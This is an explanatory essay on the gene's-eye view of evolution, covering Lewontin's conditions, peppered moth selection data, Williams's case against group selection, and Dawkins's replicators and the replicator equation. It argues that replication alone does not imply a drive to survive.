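# The gene's-eye view of evolution and the idea that replicators acquire survival drives whatever their goals

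## Natural selection, genes and three meanings of survival

The gene's-eye view explains evolution by which gene variants leave more copies of themselves. The American biologist George Williams argued for it in 1966, and the British biologist Richard Dawkins made it famous ten years later in *The Selfish Gene*, which treats genes as "replicators" and the bodies they build as their "vehicles". Many readers took a further idea from it, that anything that copies itself will eventually acquire a drive to survive, whatever its original goals. Some writers have since applied that idea to machines. The idea uses a fact about copying to predict behavior, and judging it requires knowing what biologists mean by selection and what "survival" can mean.

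Charles Darwin set out the theory of natural selection in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). He argued that organisms produce more young than can survive and that the young inherit some of the differences among their parents, so differences that help organisms reproduce become more common.

### One gene in one moth

The National Cancer Institute's *Glossary Terms* defines a gene as the unit of heredity that passes from parent to offspring. Genes are pieces of DNA, and most hold the information for making a particular protein. They sit at fixed places on chromosomes, the long threads of DNA and protein inside a cell. The DNA at a given place often comes in different versions, called alleles. An individual inherits two alleles for each such place, one from each parent, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms*. The phenotype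 is the organism's actual traits, including its build, chemistry and behavior.

The peppered moth, *Biston betularia*, shows how these fit together. Its wings are usually either pale with black speckles or almost entirely dark, and a single gene accounts for the difference. Call the dark allele C and the pale allele c. C is dominant, which means that one copy is enough to make the moth dark. A moth with CC or Cc is dark, and only a moth with cc is pale. (Other alleles of the same gene produce intermediate shades, which can be left aside here.)

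Fitness is the rate at which a type leaves copies or offspring, relative to its rivals, so a strong, healthy moth without descendants has a fitness of zero. In the peppered moth, much of the difference in fitness between pale and dark types comes from predation by birds, which the British geneticist Michael Majerus spent six years measuring in a garden near Cambridge. Each night he put one moth into each of twelve netting sleeves around tree branches. He removed the sleeves before dawn and counted the missing moths four hours after sunrise. He died before publishing his results, which Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analyzed in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*. About 21 percent of the pale moths disappeared (963 of 4,522), compared with about 29 percent of the dark moths (100 of 342). Majerus presumed that birds had eaten the missing moths, since moths rarely fly off by day,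 and he saw birds take roughly a quarter of them. He did not see what happened to the rest, and all the data come from a single hectare, but without bird predation it is hard to explain why dark moths disappeared more often.

The selection coefficient, s, measures such a difference in fitness. If a dark moth has 0.9 times the fitness of a pale one, s against dark moths is 0.1. Cook and colleagues estimated s at 0.091 per day of exposure, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.157. Adult moths live for several days, and the same team estimated s at about 0.1 to 0.2 per generation from the long decline of the dark form.

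A little algebra turns this into a forecast. Let p be the share of C among all the alleles at that place in the population, and D the share of dark moths. Every copy of C sits in a dark moth, because C is dominant, so selection multiplies the number of C copies by 1 − s. It multiplies the total number of alleles by only 1 − sD, since only dark moths pay the cost. The share of C in the next generation is therefore

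p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − sD).

In 2001 about 12 percent of the moths in Majerus's light traps were dark. If moths mate without regard to color, that puts p at about 0.062. With s at 0.2, the formula gives a p of 0.051 for the next generation, or about 10 percent of moths dark, which matches the 10 percent in the 2002 traps. This moth has one generation a year, so the formula gives 3.5 percent for 2007, but the traps that year showed about 1 percent. Either selection was stronger than 0.2 in those years, or the yearly figures, which Cook and colleagues had to read off a graph, are too rough for the comparison.

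Some copies of the pale allele are in Cc moths, which are dark, and are lost when birds eat those moths. In the gene's-eye view, an allele's fitness is therefore an average over all the bodies that carry it.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Moths, birds and soot are incidental to the process. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave Darwin's argument its most frequently cited short form, in three conditions:

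1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in build, physiology or behavior.
2. Differences in reproductive success: these different phenotypes survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while the three conditions hold. None of them requires DNA. Lewontin, a geneticist, pointed out that any correlation between parent and offspring will do, whether it comes about through chromosomes, other material in the cell or culture. The second condition leaves open why some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and it does not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, neither deprives the other of anything, but the one that divides faster will make up a growing share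 of the total.

The simplest case Lewontin described involves no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA, a relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added one strand as a template. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, and some of the miscopied strands replicated faster than the original under the conditions in the tube and came to dominate the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With that chemical present, the ordinary strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that starts as one strand in a thousand outnumbers the ordinary kind within 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every minute, so there was no selection between them. A type's fitness therefore depends on its environment, as it did for the moths, whose dark wings were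 an advantage as long as soot blackened the bark.

Philosophers of biology have since found faults in the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that fitness need not pass from parent to offspring. Suppose that tall individuals have more young than short ones in one generation, and that height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproduction. A heritable trait is enough, and Lewontin's later versions require only that. Godfrey-Smith also points out that the speed of reproduction matters. Suppose that every individual of types A and B splits into two, but that A takes one day and B takes two. Each individual has the same number of offspring, yet after ten days one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. Counting offspring misses this difference, so it is safer to think of fitness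 as a rate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several other objections to the claim that the conditions guarantee change. The philosopher Samir Okasha noticed that the parents with the most offspring might not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. The population as a whole would then have both fitness differences and heredity, but the trait would still not spread. Selection can also keep a population at a stable mixture of two types. The three conditions are best understood as producing change when nothing interferes.

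None of these repairs adds a purpose to the list. Selection can occur without anything wanting or trying. Macmillan's *Knowledge You Can Use*, a textbook passage, lists the opposite belief among common misconceptions. It explains that individuals are not "trying" to adapt, and that selection happens when some of them pass on their genes at a higher rate than others.

### Survival as outcome, function and motive

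A reader can accept all that and still easily get confused, because "survival" has three meanings in this subject and a sentence can often be read with any of them.

Survival can mean an outcome, that copies of a gene still exist, which is measured by counting them. By 2007 about 99 in 100 of the peppered moths in the Cambridge traps were pale, so the pale allele had survived there and the dark one had nearly disappeared. Copies are counted across generations, and how long any one body lasts matters only so far as it leads to more of them. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which a disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but he concludes that this kind of culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection.

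Survival can also be a trait's function, meaning that the trait is here because it kept copies of a gene in existence. This is a claim about past causes, and counting present copies cannot establish it, since an allele may persist by luck or because it sits next to a useful one. The evidence is good for the wing color of the peppered moth. Dark moths became common as industry blackened the trees and declined once the air was cleaner, and Majerus's work on bird predation provides the mechanism. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, tested the color itself. Using a model of how birds see, they compared museum specimens with photographs of bark and found that pale wings matched lichen-covered bark much more closely than dark wings. They then pinned artificial moths with printed paper wings and edible pastry bodies to lichen-covered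 trunks in unpolluted woodland. After 48 hours, the estimated chance of survival was 0.64 for the pale models and 0.43 for the dark ones.

In the remaining sense, survival is a motive, and the individual acts in order to stay in existence. A standing disposition to act this way is a survival drive, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry that a new kind of replicator will "want to survive".

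The peppered moth shows that survival does not imply a drive to survive. The pale allele outlasted its rival because pale wings hide a moth from birds, and this explanation does not depend on the moth trying to save itself. Walton and Stevens's models show this clearly, because paper and pastry have no dispositions and the pale models still lasted longer. Birds would also overlook a real pale moth that was indifferent to its own survival.

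Real moths also choose where to settle, which probably helps keep them alive. Walton and Stevens recall that the British biologist Bernard Kettlewell found dark moths settling on black stripes and pale moths on white ones, though later work found more variation among individuals and has not established how the moths choose. But the preference is for a matching surface, and Kettlewell's moths showed it on painted stripes. Behavior can have survival as its function without having survival as its aim, just as a wing can. Moths may also have dispositions that come closer to a survival drive, and flying up when disturbed is a possible example. Whether they do is a question for people who study moth behavior, because the success of the pale allele is no evidence either way.

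Darwin's own wording makes the confusion easy. Lewontin quotes Darwin applying the phrase "struggle for life" to a plant on the edge of a desert, threatened only by drought. The plant has no motive. The word "struggle" describes whether it survives, which depends on whether it has deep roots.

### The spreading claim

Many writers have drawn from Lewontin's conditions the general lesson that whatever replicates best becomes common, regardless of its other traits. This is the spreading claim. Even an advantage too small to notice in one generation is enough, given time, because it compounds. For organisms that reproduce without sex, *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin 2010) treats the selection coefficient as the speed at which one type gains on another, which is negative when the type is losing. If that speed stays constant, the ratio of the two types grows exponentially.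 A type that begins as one individual in a thousand, with an advantage of 1 percent per generation, makes up 999 in a thousand after roughly 1,400 generations. With an advantage of 10 percent, it needs about 140.

Well-established cases also support the words "regardless of its other traits". Some genes spread although they do nothing to help the organisms that carry them reproduce, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the whole replicator approach to the discovery of such genes.

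Part of the claim that the best replicators spread is close to a truism. If "replicates best" means "increases its share fastest", then the best replicator becomes common. The substantive questions are whether conditions last long enough for the growth to compound, and which traits make something a good replicator in a given environment. The second question can't be answered from the claim alone. For example, predicting whether pale or dark wings will spread also requires knowing the state of the bark and how well birds see.

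"Regardless of its other traits" means that a replicator can spread with or without a survival drive. Predicting that the drive will evolve requires assuming that some individuals have more of it than others, that their offspring inherit the difference, and that the drive yields more copies than the available alternatives, which for a moth include sitting still on lichen. These assumptions may well be true of many animals, but they concern particular creatures in particular surroundings and do not follow from the arithmetic of copying. The larger argument depends on how far the claim about spreading supports a prediction about motives, whether the replicators are genes, programs or something not yet built.

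## Why George Williams placed selection among genes

The peppered moth forecast tracked the frequency of an allele. Someone could instead have asked whether a paler population would last longer, and many biologists in the 1950s reasoned that way without noticing that they had made a choice. George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) is an argument about which things natural selection can act on and how much evidence a biologist needs before claiming that a trait exists for a purpose.

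### The good of the species

Williams traced his interest in the problem to a lecture he disliked. *George Christopher Williams* (Stearns, 2011), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes his account of hearing the termite specialist Alfred Emerson speak in Chicago about the role of death in evolution. Emerson held that animals grow old and die to make room for their successors, and Williams thought that if this was biology, he would be better off selling insurance.

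Williams's objection to explaining traits by the good of the species concerned the mechanism. Suppose that one allele makes its carriers die on schedule and a rival allele lets them live and breed for another season. Carriers of the rival leave more young, so the rival spreads, even if the species would be better off without it. Natural selection can produce a trait for the good of species only by sorting species, so that some go extinct while others survive. Williams later remarked that people who gave such explanations had not realized they were committed to this.

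The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards openly accepted a commitment of this kind. In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962) he argued that many species limit their own numbers through social conventions, because unchecked breeding could ruin their food supply and leave them to starve. He thought that animals compete for territories or rank, that the losers hold back from breeding, and that mass gatherings such as starling flocks at dusk let animals gauge how crowded they are. An individual that holds back leaves fewer young than one that does not. His explanation therefore required selection among groups to outweigh selection within them, so that groups whose members limited their breeding would outlast the others.

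Williams thought that selection inside groups explained the same behavior more simply. The ornithologist David Lack had already argued that birds lay the number of eggs from which the most young survive. If a pair with five eggs raises 80 percent of its chicks, and a pair with eight can feed only 40 percent, the smaller clutch yields four fledglings and the larger about three. In that case, a bird that lays fewer eggs than it could raises more young by doing so, and the explanation doesn't depend on the group's food supply. Williams explained fish schools in a similar way. A fish that joins a school puts other fish between itself and predators, and a school forms when many fish do this.

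### A beneficial effect is not yet a function

Williams called adaptation an "onerous" concept, meaning that anyone who uses it takes on a burden of proof. He wanted biologists to use it only where other explanations fail.

Showing that a trait is useful does not show that it is an adaptation. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Snow*, a foreword to a new edition of Williams's book, retells the example that most impressed his Oxford students. A fox runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow, and each trip flattens the snow and makes the next one easier. But the fox's paws are not an adaptation for flattening snow, because running on snow inevitably flattens it.

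*Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, discusses two more examples from Williams's book. Earthworms improve the soil, but their guts evolved because they extracted food for the worms that had them. Falling back into the water after gliding over the waves keeps a flying fish alive, but no population ever contained weightless fish for selection to remove. Sober and Wilson disagree with Williams about group selection but regard his distinction between adaptations and incidental benefits as one of his lasting contributions. By Sober's definition, a trait is an adaptation for some effect in a lineage if and only if it evolved there because selection favored it, and selection favored it because it had that effect.

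By this definition, the flying fish's fall is not an adaptation for survival, although it helps the fish survive today. A survival drive would have to meet the same definition to count as an adaptation.

Recognizing an adaptation is harder than defining one, and Williams admitted that biology had no agreed procedure for it. He compared species and looked for complexity, constancy across related species and signs of design, which he conceded were fallible. The vertebrate eye was a clear case for him, since its lens, iris and retina work together too well for chance to explain. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin dismissed the research Williams had hoped for as adaptive storytelling. Stearns finds this ironic, because Williams had insisted since 1966 that adaptation should be a last resort as an explanation.

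Dawkins qualifies the fox story by noting that selection could broaden a fox's paws for flattening snow if the path helped only that fox and its family, for example inside its own territory. If every fox in the district used the path equally, a broad-pawed fox would gain nothing over its narrow-pawed neighbors and would still have to carry the larger paws. A benefit therefore has to go to something that selection can favor over its rivals, and Williams had to work out what that was.

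### What lasts long enough for selection to act on

A small advantage compounds, but slowly. Take an allele with a 1 percent advantage in a simple haploid model, in which each individual carries one copy of the gene. To go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent, its ratio to its rival has to rise from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is

t = ln 9,801 / ln 1.01 ≈ 920.

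At 25 years per generation, that is about 23,000 years. The allele takes half of that time to reach 50 percent.

No individual lasts that long, and in a sexual species neither does a genotype, the full set of alleles that an individual carries. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a parent's alleles and puts only half of them into each egg or sperm. Williams wrote, in a passage that Dawkins quotes, that "Socrates' genes may be with us yet, but not his genotype".

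Williams built this requirement into his definition of a gene, which is "any hereditary information for which there is a favorable or unfavorable selection bias" several or many times larger than its own rate of change. If s is the advantage of a piece of hereditary material, and u is the chance that mutation or shuffling alters a copy of it in one generation, the number of intact copies relative to rivals changes each generation by a factor of about (1 + s)(1 − u). When s is 0.01 and u is one in 100,000, the factor is above one, and about 99 percent of the copies would remain unaltered after 920 generations. For the whole genotype of a sexually reproducing animal, u is nearly 1, which no realistic advantage can offset.

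A gene in this sense has no fixed length and need not be the protein-coding unit that medical glossaries describe. If shuffling breaks up a long stretch of chromosome one time in a hundred, a 1 percent advantage is not enough for the stretch to spread while it is rare, because 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than one. A shorter piece with the same advantage spreads because shuffling breaks it up less often. A whole genotype can also meet Williams's condition where organisms reproduce by cloning themselves, because it passes on intact.

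Williams answered the objection that genes act together, and so have no effects of their own, by arguing that however much a gene depends on others, substituting it for its rival "will have an arithmetic mean effect on fitness" in any given population. The other genes are part of the environment in which a gene is selected. The pale moth allele, for example, had an average effect on fitness across the pale and dark moths that carried it.

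Lewontin and Sober objected in 1982 that an average of this kind can hide the causes. Suppose that AA and aa individuals each have 0.8 times the fitness of Aa individuals, and that the two alleles are equally common. Each allele then has an average fitness of 0.9, so neither becomes more common, even though individuals differ in fitness every generation. Gene averages still correctly predict which allele will increase, but the objection limits what they can explain. Williams defended his approach in 1985, and by 1992 he saw selection among individuals as the mechanism of selection among genes. He also came to treat the gene as information, distinct from the DNA molecules that carry it.

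An allele can complete its 920 generations without benefiting the species, and selection among genes does not respond to the risk of future extinction. According to Stearns, Williams held that this selection need not increase, among other things, a species' numbers or its chances of long-term survival.

Williams thought that groups did badly by the same standard. A population's makeup is less stable than a gene, and populations are far fewer and turn over much more slowly. With so few groups, luck has a large effect on which ones survive. Self-sacrifice also has to become common in a group before the group can benefit, but it loses ground to selfishness while it is rare. Only chance could get it past that stage, which Williams thought would take a "rather improbable concatenation of population parameters".

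### The sex-ratio test

These are arguments in principle, but Williams also wanted a trait that the two kinds of selection would shape differently, and he chose the ratio of sons to daughters.

Sober's *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern* traces the argument about individuals to Carl Düsing in 1884, though most biologists know it from R. A. Fisher's version of 1930. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If 20 males and 80 females produce 400 young, the average male has 20 and the average female has 5. A parent with sons then gets four times as many grandchildren per child as a parent with daughters. Alleles that lead to more sons therefore spread until the ratio is even, when the advantage disappears. The argument works even if a few males do most of the mating, because only the averages matter. Fisher added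 that selection equalizes the total resources parents put into each sex, which gives equal numbers only if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

Selection among groups would favor unequal sex ratios. Because one male can fertilize many females, a group with room to grow would do best with a surplus of daughters. A group about to exhaust its food would do best with a surplus of sons, because having fewer females would slow its growth. Williams reported that the ratio was close to one in all well-studied animals that always reproduce sexually, including humans, fruit flies and farm animals. He took this as strong evidence against group selection.

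Williams's evidence was weaker than he thought. In mammals, a father's X and Y chromosomes go into equal numbers of sperm, so an even sex ratio would appear even if selection had done nothing recently to maintain it. His general statement was also wrong, since many insects produce far more daughters than sons. Sober notes that it was wrong even given what biologists knew in 1966.

Hamilton (1967), in *Extraordinary sex ratios*, accounted for those insects a year later. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton imagined a parasitic wasp whose young hatch inside a host and mate with one another there, after which the fertilized daughters fly off to find new hosts. Suppose that n females lay equal broods in one host, that the others make a fraction x of their young sons, and that one female makes a fraction y. She gains grandchildren through her daughters, in proportion to 1 − y, and through her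 sons, who father a share y / (y + (n − 1)x) of the young of all the daughters in that host. No other choice of y does better when everyone produces the fraction

x = (n − 1) / 2n.

Two females sharing a host should produce 25 percent sons, five should produce 40 percent, and twenty should produce 47.5 percent, which is close to Fisher's 50 percent. For a lone female the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters, since any more would only compete with their brothers.

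The formula predicts a different ratio for each number of females, so it is easier to refute than the claim that ratios are usually even. The biologist Edward Allen Herre later found that fig wasps in Panama produced a larger proportion of sons when females shared a fig, which is the direction of change the formula predicts. Sober writes that females of another parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, should adjust their broods in the same way if they can detect how many others are laying.

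Hamilton's model also reopened the question of group selection, which Williams had hoped to settle. A female sharing a host does better than her companion by having more sons, but hosts with more daughters send out more fertilized females. Sober describes the predicted sex ratio as a compromise between selection within groups and selection among them. Hamilton had mentioned this reading in a footnote, and Williams accepted it in 1992. On this reading, the sex ratios of these insects are evidence for group selection.

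### The return of group selection

Wilson and Sober revived group selection with groups that are usually much smaller and shorter-lived than the ones Wynne-Edwards had in mind. They define an altruist as an individual that is less fit than the selfish members of its own group, in a population where groups with more altruists are fitter overall. An invented example shows how altruism can then spread. Two groups of 100 start with 80 and 20 altruists. In the first, each altruist leaves 2.4 offspring and each selfish member leaves 2.6. In the second, where less help is available, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4. The share of altruists falls in both groups, from 80 to about 79 percent and from 20 to about 18 percent. In the two groups together it rises from 50 to about 57 percent, because the first group grows much more.

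If the groups then stay apart, selfishness spreads within each one and eventually displaces altruism. Altruism keeps rising only if the groups repeatedly mix and re-form with unequal shares of altruists. Families produce this inequality because relatives tend to carry the same alleles, and Hamilton's rule about helping kin covers that case. Sober and Wilson agree with their opponents Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen that the two ways of accounting give the same answer. If Hamilton's calculation uses the correlation between interacting individuals instead of family relatedness, altruism increases exactly when selection among groups is stronger than selection within them.

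Sober and Wilson still disagree with Gardner and Grafen about whether altruism that evolves by group selection is an adaptation of groups only. Sober and Wilson accept what they call Williams' Principle, that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. If every group is entirely altruistic or entirely selfish and altruism takes over, no selection has happened within groups, so they count altruism as an adaptation of groups only. Gardner and Grafen count it as an adaptation of individuals too, since each altruist behaves as if to maximize the spread of its genes, including the copies in others. Sober and Wilson note the irony that they, two critics of Williams, are defending him against his own followers.

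Group selection is no easier to define. Suppose that some zebra herds contain only fast runners and others only slow ones. All the differences in fitness lie between herds, but calling this group selection would be odd, because a zebra's chances depend on its own speed. Sober and Wilson reply that a herd counts as a group for this purpose only if its members affect one another's fitness through the trait in question. Samir Okasha compares the rival ways of dividing selection between the levels in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006).

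Part of the quarrel comes from vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates four questions that biologists and philosophers have asked under that heading. Prosocial World (2012) quotes complaints from both camps. The biologist E. O. Wilson objected that "relatedness" had come to mean whatever makes Hamilton's inequality work, and an opponent of "group selection" objected that people use that term for many different things.

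Other disagreements are about the facts. Dawkins answers the revival of group selection by arguing that individuals have complex organs such as eyes and wings, while species, groups and ecosystems have nothing comparable. He sees what groups do as a by-product of what their members do. Living in groups can benefit each member through warmth, shared vigilance or success in hunting large prey, and the usual models of these cases do not include group benefit. His claim is strongest for species and ecosystems. It is harder to apply to an insect colony with sterile workers, which is integrated in some of the ways a body is, although Williams explained such colonies by the close kinship of their members.

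Williams later moved some way toward his critics. In *Natural Selection: Domains, Levels, and Challenges* (1992), he agreed with Gould that selection among species and larger branches of the evolutionary tree had greatly affected the history of life. He judged the slow replacement of alleles within populations an "utterly inadequate account" of that history as a whole. But he did not concede that selection among species or larger branches builds adaptations like the eye, so his 1966 call for restraint still applied to claims about what groups are designed to do.

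The concession did not affect his reason for counting genes. Sober and Wilson observe that if altruists carry one allele and selfish individuals another, one allele outlasts its rival whether altruism or selfishness spreads. The permanence of genes explains why the effects of selection accumulate in them, but it doesn't show whether an allele spreads by helping a single body, a family or a larger group.

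## Replicators and vehicles in Richard Dawkins's account

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins adopted the argument about the permanence of genes that Williams had written for professional biologists, and retold it for general readers as a history. The early chapters begin before there were genes, with molecules in the ancient sea, and continue to animals. Dawkins explains both by the same process, in which some things leave more copies than others.

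### The first copying molecules

Dawkins supposed that simple molecules collected in the seas of the early Earth, and that sunlight and other sources of energy joined some of them into larger ones. At some point, a molecule that could copy itself formed by accident, and he called it the replicator. He pictured a chain of building blocks, each of which attracts loose blocks of its own kind from the water. The loose blocks line up in the same order, join together and come away as a second chain. The accident was very improbable in any one year, but it needed to happen only once in hundreds of millions of years. No such molecule survives, and Dawkins offered the account as a plausible reconstruction.

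Copying errors produced several kinds of replicator in the water. Dawkins named three qualities that would make one kind more common than another. The first is longevity, because a molecule that lasts longer has more time to make copies. The second is fecundity, or speed of copying. A kind that copies itself every hour soon outnumbers one that does so every week, even if its molecules fall apart much sooner. The third is copying fidelity. Dawkins imagined two kinds that last equally long and copy equally fast, but one makes a mistake in one copy out of ten and the other in one out of a hundred. If each molecule makes one copy per round, the first kind multiplies by 1.9 per round and the second by 1.99. After 20 rounds, the more accurate kind is about two and a half times as common.

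The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) notes that Dawkins's notion of longevity still included the stability of individual molecules in 1976, while by 1982 he meant the persistence of a type through its line of copies. No physical gene lasts long, because it loses half its material each time it replicates, but its sequence endures.

As replicators multiplied, the loose building blocks ran short. Some replicators happened to break up rival molecules and use the pieces, while others happened to surround themselves with a protective wall of protein. Dawkins suggested that these walls led to the first living cells. He called such containers "survival machines", and in his account plants and animals, including humans, are elaborate later versions of them. He added that the competing molecules had no feelings about the struggle and did not know it was happening.

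### Vehicles and interactors

In 1976 Dawkins defined a gene as a portion of chromosome that might last for enough generations to serve as a unit of selection. This was narrower than Williams's definition, which covered any hereditary information. Dawkins's term "replicator" was broader than "gene". In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) he used it for "anything in the universe of which copies are made", including things outside biology, such as the tunes and ideas he called memes.

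Because the class of replicators is so broad, Dawkins divided it in two ways between 1978 and 1982. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's chapter on units and levels of selection in *The Cambridge Companion to the Philosophy of Biology* illustrates one division with a chicken. The DNA in a chicken's egg is a germ-line replicator, because it could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies. The DNA in the wing is a dead-end replicator, because it copies itself as the wing grows but the line stops when the chicken dies. The other division is between active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied, and passive ones, which have no effect on the body. A passive stretch of DNA can become common by luck, but it has no effects for selection to favor.

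Dawkins cared most about replicators that are both active and germ-line, because he expected the world to fill with adaptations for preserving them. A chicken has far more DNA in dead-end cells than in its eggs. Those cells die in large numbers while the bird is alive, and their work matters to selection because it helps copies of the same genes in the germ line.

He also defined a "vehicle" as a fairly discrete entity that houses replicators and that one can regard as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators that ride inside it". The American philosopher David Hull had proposed a different term, "interactor", in 1980. *The Replicator in Retrospect* (Godfrey-Smith, 2000) gives Hull's later definitions. A replicator passes on its structure largely intact through successive copyings. An interactor deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some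 replicators leave more copies than others. In the peppered moth, the wing-color alleles are the replicators and the moths are the interactors.

Dawkins's "vehicle" and Hull's "interactor" often refer to the same organism, but "vehicle" implies a purpose. Dawkins defines a vehicle as something that one can regard as built to preserve its contents, while Hull's definition requires only that what happens to the interactor affects the copying. One thing can also be both replicator and interactor. Spiegelman's RNA strands had no bodies, and each strand's own properties determined how quickly the enzyme copied it.

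Hull and Dawkins disagreed about whether an organism that reproduces without sex can be a replicator. Hull allowed that it can, since it passes on nearly its whole structure. Dawkins accepted only its genome as a replicator, partly because an organism does not pass on changes to its body. If an aphid loses a leg, its daughters still have six legs, whereas they do inherit a mutation in its DNA. Biologists have since found some chemical changes to DNA and its packaging that pass between generations, so the contrast is less sharp than it seemed in 1982.

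Dawkins later made vehicles less important in his theory. A spider's web affects the survival of the spider's genes as much as its legs do, so he counted the web as part of the spider's phenotype, although it lies outside the body. *The Extended Phenotype* takes its title from this idea and also applies it to parasites. Some snails infected with parasitic flukes have unusually thick shells. A thick shell protects the snail but uses material that could have gone into reproduction. Dawkins suggested that the thickening might be an adaptation of the fluke, caused by fluke genes, because flukes gain from a durable snail and lose little if it has fewer young.

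By 1994 Dawkins was writing that he had coined "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it", but he has kept the distinction between replicators and vehicles. In *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, he calls both units of selection, but in different senses, since the replicator gets itself copied and the vehicle works to copy the replicators it inherited.

Phrases like "gets itself copied" have drawn objections. Lewontin wrote in 1991 that genes do not replicate themselves, because a cell's proteins make the copies, using the genes as models. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no biologist ever thought a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start copying itself, although people have often overlooked the machinery that does the copying. Godfrey-Smith argues that if a replicator must be able to copy itself, genes do not qualify. But if it only has to take part in a process that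 produces similar things, human thumbs qualify, because people with thumbs tend to have children with thumbs.

His own answer keeps the concept but requires less of it. He argues that evolution does not always need replicators in the strict sense, with one persisting structure that selection favors over many generations. He also argues, against a rival proposal by the philosopher James Griesemer, that a parent's material need not become part of its offspring. Retroviruses, for example, copy their sequence from RNA into DNA and back into RNA, and no part of the parent strand need end up in the descendant.

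### What "selfish" means

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins defined altruism and selfishness by their effects. An entity is altruistic if it behaves so as to increase another's welfare at its own expense, and selfish behavior has the opposite effect. "Welfare" here means chances of survival. He stressed that these definitions are "behavioural, not subjective", and that he was not discussing the psychology of motives. A gene can therefore be selfish in this sense without having motives.

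A gene competes only with the other alleles for the same place on the chromosome, because one can become more common there only if another becomes rarer. Like Williams, Dawkins treated genes at other places as part of a gene's environment, and a gene usually does better if it works well with them. He used "the selfish gene" to mean all the copies of a particular bit of DNA in the world, not a single molecule. This is why a selfish gene can produce an unselfish animal, such as a parent that risks its life for young that carry the same allele. Dawkins later wrote that the publisher Tom Maschler might have been right to want the book called *The Immortal Gene*.

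Dawkins (1982), in *Replicators and Vehicles*, was stricter about the language of purpose. He accepted that wings are "for" flying and webs are "for" catching insects, but wrote that DNA "is not 'for' anything". If we speak of purposes at all, he argued, adaptations are for preserving DNA, and DNA simply exists. In terms of the three kinds of survival, preserving genes is the function of a wing, but survival is only an outcome for the genes themselves.

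Dawkins did not always avoid writing about genes as if they were agents. Godfrey-Smith traces much of the moral and political reaction to his books to hints of agency in the way he writes about genes, as when he describes organisms as "lumbering robots". Lloyd finds the same assumption of agency in his claim that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries of evolution, since he counts something as a beneficiary only if it starts the chain of causes. Godfrey-Smith thinks that talk of ultimate benefit is metaphor, because there are facts about which things last and multiply, and about which traits helped them, but no further fact about who ultimately benefits.

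### The replicator equation

The arithmetic behind the metaphor is short. Let nᵢ be the number of replicators of type i, and let fᵢ be its growth rate per copy, so that dnᵢ/dt = fᵢnᵢ. The whole population grows at the average of these rates, f̄, weighted by how common each type is. A type's share of the population, xᵢ, therefore grows at the difference between its own rate and the average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

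Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published this equation in a 1978 paper on evolutionary game theory. In 1983, Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it the replicator equation, borrowing Dawkins's term. This form leaves out mutation and chance.

Dawkins's three qualities enter through f. Suppose that each replicator makes b copies per hour, that a fraction q of them are accurate, and that a replicator has a chance d per hour of breaking up. If inaccurate copies do not work at all, then

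f = bq − d.

Two invented types show how a less accurate, shorter-lived type can grow faster. Type A makes 0.2 copies per hour, all accurate, and has a 0.05 chance per hour of breaking up, so its average life is 20 hours and its f is 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.15. Type B makes 0.5 copies per hour, of which 90 percent are accurate, and has a 0.25 chance per hour of breaking up, so its average life is 4 hours and its f is 0.45 − 0.25, or 0.20.

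With two types, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_B − f_A), where x is the share of B. If B starts at 1 percent, its share rises by only about 0.05 percentage points per hour at first, then faster as B becomes more common. After t hours, the ratio of B to A has grown by a factor of e^(0.05t), so B reaches half the population after ln 99 / 0.05, or about 92 hours, and 99 percent after about 184.

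The equation includes only one property of each type, fᵢ. Anything else about A or B, including what it is made of, how it behaves and whether it has goals, can affect the result only by changing f. A habit of avoiding danger that cuts a type's d by 0.05 per hour raises f as much as a chemical change that adds 0.05 accurate copies per hour. If the habit also takes time away from copying and reduces accurate copies by 0.06 per hour, selection removes it, even though individuals with it live longer.

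### True by definition

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins acknowledged that this is true by definition. He wrote that any gene that behaves so as to increase its own survival chances at the expense of its alleles will, "by definition, tautologously, tend to survive". People have long objected that "survival of the fittest" is circular in the same way, because the fittest are simply those that survive.

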